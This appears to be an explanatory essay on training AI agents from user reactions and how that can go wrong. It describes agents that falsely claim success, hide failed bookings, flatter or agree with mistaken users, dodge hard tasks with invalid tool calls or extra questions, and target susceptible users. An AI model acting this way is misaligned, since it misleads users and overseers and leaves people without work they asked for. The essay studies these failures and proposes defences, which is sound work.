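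Tests with checkable answers can separate these possibilities because they don't depend on a judge's taste. IFEval uses instructions, such as a word limit, and a program can check whether the model followed them. After Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, its IFEval score rose from 83.9 to 85.0. After training on the same number of unfiltered WildChat conversations, the model's IFEval score rose to 84.5, but its score on difficult mathematics and coding requests fell slightly.

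Accurate complaints can produce larger gains. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in a mathematical solution without correcting it. Training on the revised solutions raised a model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, so these complaints were far more reliable than ordinary ones. The contrast suggests a company should put more effort into choosing good complaints than into collecting more.

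### Filters to apply before training

A complaint that a reply is too long may apply to one person only. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 36% preferred concise replies and 50% preferred detailed ones. A general model trained on both groups' complaints would receive contradictory training examples. To avoid this, developers can keep only complaints about facts, logic, safety or missing information, which is roughly the rule Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave their model. Jin and colleagues instead included a summary of the user's preferences in each training example, so the model could learn to write short replies for people who want them.

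**User error.** Some users object to correct answers. In the earlier example, 45 of 105 objections were to correct answers, so 43% of the pairs would train the model to reject a correct answer. Discarding every pair whose original answer passed the check used in that example would leave about 54 useful pairs and 2 harmful ones, reducing the harmful share to 4%.

Jin and colleagues discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original reply. This removes some bad pairs, but a reward model that scores style above substance will also remove real fixes, so checking the revision directly is better where possible. If the user left something out of the request, such as wanting an Excel file, developers can add it before training. The model would then learn to produce Excel when a request asks for it.

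Users may complain when a model correctly refuses a request, and a preference pair built from that complaint would train the model to comply. Liu and colleagues found refusals in only about 2.5% of LMSYS replies and under 1% of WildChat replies. At 2.5%, a set of 20,000 pairs would still contain 500 refusals. Shi and colleagues instructed the model that wrote the preferred replies to make them safe, and removed some conversations with an automatic moderation tool.

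Filters of this kind may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on "love" reactions to Meta's chatbot was biased against safe replies, and that a light safety filter on the training data barely reduced this bias. Developers can judge refusals more reliably by checking each refused request against the company's rules, without using the complaint as evidence. If the refusal was correct, they can drop the pair or make a clearer refusal the preferred reply.

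A few people can supply a large share of the complaints. If one user contributes 200 of 1,000 training pairs, they supply 20% of the training set. A limit of five pairs per user would reduce this to 0.6%, if nobody else exceeds the limit. Near-identical complaints about the same fault should count once, so a developer who reports twice that dates come out as plain numbers would supply one pair. Large groups of similar requests also need checking. Jin and colleagues left out all WildChat requests related to the image generator Midjourney to improve data quality.

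**Malicious feedback.** Some users deliberately give false feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one ordinary user's feedback could change a model's answers for everyone, which is another reason to limit how much weight each user's feedback gets. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself tell harmless from hostile feedback.

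Removing unreliable contributors can greatly reduce a model's errors. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) trained a safety classifier on labels from equal numbers of helpful people and trolls who reversed their labels. The classifier's error rate was 31% when it learned from everyone and 8% when the researchers removed all of the trolls' data. It was 4% when every contributor was helpful and no data had to be removed. A company can't identify every troll, and probably has a much smaller share of them, but it can look for users whose complaints repeatedly contradict answers it has verified and exclude all their complaints from training.

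## What goes wrong when an agent is rewarded for satisfied users

Training can teach an agent to prevent complaints without doing better work. Filtering bad complaints out of the training data doesn't recover the ones that users never make.

A hypothetical agent attempts 100 tasks and fails at 20 of them. If it admits its failures, 12 users complain. If it claims success instead, only 4 users notice and complain before the session ends. Both versions complete 80 tasks, but if each complaint subtracts a point, the version that falsely claims success gets a higher reward.

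Such a reward can even be higher for lying than for real improvement. In this example, users complain about 60% of the failures the agent admits and 20% of those it hides. If the agent hid all 20 failures, it would get 4 complaints. If developers halved the number of failures and the agent admitted the remaining 10, it would get 6.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Failures admitted | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
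| Admits its failures | 80 | 20 | 12 |
| Claims success every time | 80 | 0 | 4 |
| Fails half as often and admits it | 90 | 10 | 6 |

An honest agent would get fewer complaints than the one that claims success every time only if it failed at 6 tasks or fewer. An agent that hides its failures could fail at 59 tasks and still get fewer complaints than an honest agent that fails at 20.

### How a complaint count separates from the work

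A complaint count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of the thing they care about. If a detector does the counting, and false alarms are ignored, the result depends on four factors:

flagged failures = failures × share that users notice × share of those they complain about × share of those complaints that the detector recognises

Halving any one of the four halves the result, but only halving the first improves the work. Before training, the other three may be fairly stable, so the count is a reasonable guide to how often the agent fails. Training then makes any behaviour that lowers the count more likely, and the last three factors are often easier to change than the first. An agent can lower them in several ways:

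- It can flatter the user. A developer who has just read that their design is excellent may be slower to mention that the dates come out as plain numbers.
- It can agree. If a patient insists that the clinic is open until eight, agreeing avoids an argument.
- It can hide a failure, for example by confirming an appointment that it never booked.
- It can avoid hard tasks by declining them, asking yet another question or doing only the easy part.
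- It can steer users away from words the detector knows. If every reply ends with "Option A or option B?", even a furious user may type only "B".
- It can drive unhappy users off with slow or repetitive replies, since people who leave send no more complaints.

The agent doesn't need to plan any of this. Its replies vary, and training makes the kinds that happen to get fewer complaints more common.

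### When training on approval increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward model learns from people's preferences. In an idealised version of this training, the probability of each reply changes as follows:

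new probability ∝ old probability × e^(s × reward)

The number s is the strength of the optimisation. If a model agrees with a mistaken user in 30% of its replies before training, and the reward differs by one point between agreeing and correcting, the formula gives:

| Strength (s) | Share agreeing if agreement scores higher | Share agreeing if correction scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
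| 1 | 54% | 14% |
| 2 | 76% | 5% |

The same training therefore increases or reduces sycophancy depending on which kind of reply the reward model prefers. Real rewards also vary among replies of the same kind, so under strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can increase sycophancy even when corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. In a second test, a model wrote several answers to each question and the researchers kept the one with the highest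 score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that ratings from users may cause more sycophancy than ratings from paid annotators, because the person with the mistaken belief also judges the answer. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), a conceptual paper, suggests a related cause, that a single reward mixes dissatisfaction with wrong content and dissatisfaction with social discomfort. A patient might give a thumbs-down to a useless offer of a 4:15 appointment and also to the correct but unwelcome answer that Thursday has no openings after 6. Both replies would get the same reward, although only the first was wrong.

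Even a reward that always scores correct answers highest can encourage a model to agree with the user. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a reward in a medical chat experiment that gives full credit for a correct answer and partial credit for an incorrect one that agrees with the user's leading question. Suppose full credit were one point and partial credit half a point. A model with a 30% chance of finding the right answer would average 0.3 by trying to answer correctly, assuming its wrong attempts didn't agree with the user, but would get 0.5 by agreeing. Such a reward encourages the model to answer easy questions correctly and agree with the user on hard ones.

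### What happened in deployed products

#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, such as those to memory and training data, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed one change at a time. The ratings therefore plausibly contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

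Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. A small group of users had tried it in a comparison with the old version and seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's other tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive user reactions. Monitoring that included user feedback helped the company recognise the problem within two days of completing the release.

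#### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

An experiment at Meta was more informative because it changed only the weight on user reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. It combined this model's score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and tested three versions of a Llama 3 model in its live chatbot. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

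| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means about 1,280 per million prompts instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 1% to 19%.

Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one as an average message. Models that Meta trained on hearts became more cheerful and closed conversations more often. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. The researchers report visible reward hacking (raising the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage) only when hearts had the higher weight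 in training. But even at the lower weight, the model said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. A booking agent that wished the patient a wonderful day instead of asking "Shall I book it?" would be pleasant but would not get the appointment booked.

Before this experiment, the reward model had predicted how often users gave hearts to ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. The developers had not trained those versions to get hearts, so the correlation couldn't show what such training would do. When they did train for hearts, users gave more of them, as the reward model predicted, but the helpfulness score did not rise with them. That score is itself a proxy, because it comes from a reward model that learned from paid annotators.

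#### Live training of a coding agent

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the code editor company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. Cursor can release a new version of the model as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The researchers give no uncertainty ranges for these figures and don't say whether they are relative changes or percentage points.

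Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as negative examples. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits had fallen steeply and changed the reward.

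This second case shows how an agent can improve a reasonable metric by avoiding hard tasks. If 90% of 80 easy edits and 50% of 20 risky edits stay in the code, 82% of all the edits last. An agent that skips the risky edits raises that share to 90%, but the developer ends up with 72 lasting edits instead of 82.

#### Conversations that users liked and might regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how users rated conversations with Claude that could leave them worse informed or less in control of their decisions, which the researchers call disempowerment potential. Examples include Claude validating a false belief, making moral judgements on a user's behalf, and writing personal messages that the user sends unchanged. The researchers used an automatic classifier to look for these patterns in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up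 or thumbs-down.

Interactions with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it had written and the conversation contained signs of harm, often including regret. This pattern suggests that users give lower ratings when they recognise harm, so ratings are least reliable when the model has misled users without their noticing.

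Severe cases are rare: the most common type, severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Some of the approval may be deserved, since it can be sensible to ask for help with a difficult letter.

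Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, then selected the reply to each prompt that the reward model scored highest. The share of disempowering replies changed little. The reward model did not show the strong preference for such replies that the raw ratings suggested, but using it didn't make them much less common either.

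### What happens with simulated users

#### Learning to hide a failed booking

Simulation lets researchers study harmful training without exposing real people to it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Language models played the users and gave positive or negative feedback, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the agent on that feedback.

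In one scenario, the agent tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the agent mentioned the error. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask for more information as if it had never tried to book. It also learned to question whether the trip was a good idea, since a user who drops the plan won't complain about the missing ticket.

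Another scenario involved conversations like those with a therapist. Here only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the agent for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The agent learned to recognise these users from details in their messages and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Such targeting is hard to find by sampling. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user:

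0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13

An agent trained to avoid complaints could use the same kind of cue to identify users who rarely complain, and then do worse work for them. Williams and colleagues didn't test this, but the reward would have the same structure.

The simulation shows what training on exploitable feedback can do, but it doesn't measure how common such feedback is. The researchers designed the users to reward bad behaviour, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. But harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one small model.

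#### Rewarding a simulated user's emotions

Other researchers use simulated emotions as a reward, mostly to train models for emotional support. In *RLVER* (2025), a simulated user has an emotion score from 0 to 100, which changes after every reply. The reward is the final score divided by 100. *EIBench* (2026) tracks two scores, one for how upset or resistant the simulated user is and another for how willing they are to trust and engage with the model. The reward is a weighted average of how much each has improved or worsened.

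*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) applies a similar method to agents that carry out tasks. After each possible reply, the simulated user's next emotion counts as +1 if it is positive, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it is negative. Training then favours replies that do better than the alternatives. At the clinic, the results might be:

| Possible reply | Is it true or useful? | Patient's next emotion |
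|---|---|---|
| "Thursday has no openings after 6." | True | −1 |
| "Would another day suit you?" | Useful | 0 |
| "You're booked for Thursday at 6:30." | False | +1 |

If the user's emotion were the only reward, training would favour an agent that says it has booked an appointment when it hasn't. An agent that handles real appointments would need a second reward based on whether the booking is in the calendar.

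*RLVER* presents its score as a guard against reward hacking because the simulation calculates it by a fixed procedure instead of an opaque reward model. This makes the score easier to inspect, but a simulated patient who wrongly believes they have an appointment will still be happy. The trust score in *EIBench* has the same weakness, since the patient would trust the agent until they arrived at the clinic.

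*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this kind of reward more adaptable by generating different criteria for each turn, because a distressed person may need to be heard first and want advice later. Adding these criteria to the method from *RLVER* improved its scores on three benchmarks with three different LLM judges. The paper warns that such a reward can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and recommends monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance, which high scores from LLM judges don't rule out.

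### The case for learning from user reactions

Ignoring how users react would leave many failures undiscovered. A test for the order export might check that the file opens but not check the dates, while a developer who needs the dates will notice at once if they are wrong. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Complaints that describe a fault can also help a model fix its reply.

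Jackson and colleagues make the strongest argument for going further and using users' reactions as a reward. Developers can simulate a computer far more accurately than the person using it, they argue, so a model trained only on artificial tasks will learn some wrong lessons about people. Real users are also harder to fool than a benchmark because they need working code. When the model does find a way to cheat, the researchers say, each attempt serves as a bug report that helps developers improve the training.

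This argument works when users soon find out that something is wrong. In the example with 100 tasks, 16 of the 20 hidden failures produce no complaint, so developers get no bug report from them. Cursor also noticed the fall in editing by monitoring edits, not from user complaints about the extra questions. Its live results are the best evidence here that developers can train on user reactions and get lasting changes in the code. But part of the reward comes from edits, so edit survival is not a fully independent test.

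Meta's researchers add that expert annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. They found that users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This suggests that hearts measure something users value, but people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

Replacing users with paid annotators wouldn't solve the problem either, because the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe can start with any rater who prefers agreement. According to Williams and colleagues, annotators do have one advantage over users: the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't learn to exploit that person's particular weaknesses.

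User reactions are therefore most useful for finding cases to investigate. Using them as a reward is riskier, and the added risk depends on the safeguards.

### Checking the outcome

The most direct remedy is to reward completed tasks and penalise false claims of completion. If each verified success earns a point and each false claim of success loses one, the three agents in the first table score 80, 60 and 90. The highest score now goes to the agent that fails least, and the lowest to the one that hides its failures.

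A booking agent is easy to check because the user can look for the appointment in the calendar. Coding agents' reports need closer inspection. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports. Their detector, which compares each claim with the record of what the agent did, reached a macro-F1 of 93.06% on 419 of these reports. The language model behind the detector scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to look for such claims. However, these reports came from ordinary sessions, and an agent trained to get past the detector might learn to phrase false claims in ways that it misses.

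A judge that relies on the agent's own account is much weaker. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulates an agent's environment learned to insert assurances of success. The judge gave it higher scores even though its accuracy didn't improve.

Blocking one kind of cheating can also encourage another. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the agent from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. A check that examined only claimed bookings would miss these cases. The check should start from the user's original request and count it as unfulfilled if the user gives up after an error.

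Many tasks, such as giving relationship advice or designing a website, have no outcome that a program can verify. For these, a company has to rely on people's judgement, including its users'.

### Asking users later

A delayed rating gives users time to discover what the agent hid. If 15 of the 20 people with hidden failures have found them after a week, the agent that claimed success will have 15 complaints. The honest agent will still have about 12, or fewer if early warning helped people fix the problem, so it does better on the delayed count.

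OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and was revising its methods to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This plan doesn't show that the change works, though the low ratings from Claude users who regretted what they had done offer some support. But measuring satisfaction later helps only if users discover the problem, and those who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it.

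Delayed ratings are also scarce. If 10% of users answered a survey a week later, the company would receive 1.5 complaints per 100 tasks about the agent that claimed success and 1.2 about the honest one. The company would need about 23,000 tasks from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Companies could instead measure whether users return, which requires no survey. Meta's researchers caution that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from a single reply. Retention is also a proxy, since people may return because the agent did good work or because they have come to depend on it for decisions they used to make themselves.

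### Keeping a measure out of training

A held-out measure is one that the training doesn't use, so a change in it can show that the reward no longer tracks the real goal. Meta's count of follow-up questions served this purpose. OpenAI had no such measure for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, and said afterwards that it would add one to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even if users in a live comparison like the new version.

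Before training begins, developers can check a reward model by writing agreeing and correcting answers to the same questions and seeing which kind it scores higher. When Shapira and colleagues did this, the difference in scores predicted whether selecting the highest-scoring answers would raise or lower sycophancy. A company could run the same check with honest and dishonest reports of a failed task.

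A general benchmark can easily miss the harm. Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks on their harmful models and often found little or no change from the original model. They found no change when the agent had learned to target 2% of users. The test therefore has to use conversations like those in training, including conversations with the kinds of user who never complain.

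A held-out measure also loses its value if developers repeatedly use it to choose models, just as a detector's test set does if they use it to choose prompts. At its fastest pace of one version every five hours, Cursor would test about 140 versions a month. Developers can reduce this problem by regularly replacing part of the test set and reserving another part for occasional audits.

### Limiting how strongly training pursues approval

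Giving user reactions a small weight limits the damage but doesn't necessarily prevent it. In Meta's test, cutting the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced the loss in helpfulness from 16% to 4%. Theory also predicts that when the reward favours agreement, even weak optimisation increases it, so limiting optimisation can reduce the growth in sycophancy but not prevent it. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, so even stopping training early may not prevent it.

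The researchers at Meta suggest rewarding a reply for predicted hearts only if it already scores highly for helpfulness. A cheerful goodbye in the middle of a task would then earn no reward. They left this for future work, and its success would still depend on how well the helpfulness score identifies false claims.

Another approach is to subtract the extra reward that agreement gets. In the earlier example, agreeing replies scored one point too high, so taking one point off them whenever the user is wrong would keep their share at 30%, however strong the optimisation. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, the right penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy with the smallest possible change to the trained model. They didn't train a model with this penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which penalising agreement reduced sycophancy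 when the system picked the highest-scoring of several replies.

The penalty requires reliably recognising both a false belief and agreement with it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a model can support a user's view without saying it agrees, by leaving out the evidence against that view. Training against an imperfect agreement detector could encourage such replies.

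*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty for mirroring the user's emotions instead:

penalty = 0.1 × max(0, emotional similarity − 0.3)

A reply with a similarity of 0.8 would lose 0.05 points, and one at 0.3 or below would lose nothing. The paper offers these values as a theoretical starting point. The penalty might discourage a model from joining in with a user's anger, but it would not discourage a false booking confirmation written in a neutral tone.

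Adding safety examples to the training data has also had limited success. Williams and colleagues drew up to 75% of the data from such examples, and the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. The models still scored better on some standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have overestimated the benefit.

### Using the detector only for monitoring

A company can keep its frustration detector out of the reward and use it only to choose conversations for people to read, so the agent gets no direct benefit from avoiding complaints. The evidence for this approach is indirect. User feedback helped expose the GPT-4o problem after release, and Cursor found one of the ways Composer gamed its reward by monitoring a metric that the reward did not protect.

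Even if a company keeps complaints out of training, it can still favor agents that hide their failures if it selects releases by complaint rate. Suppose ten versions of an agent each fail at 20 of 100 tasks, but one happens to hide its failures and gets 4 complaints while each of the others gets 12. A manager who releases the version with the fewest complaints will choose the one that hides its failures. OpenAI took a similar risk when it launched the GPT-4o update because test users liked it.

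To guard against this, a company can check a random sample of tasks from every version, including those that drew no complaint, and compare complaints with verified failures. In the example, the honest versions get 12 complaints for 20 failures, while the dishonest one gets 4 for 20. If complaints per failure fall sharply, the company should find out why before treating the lower complaint rate as an improvement.
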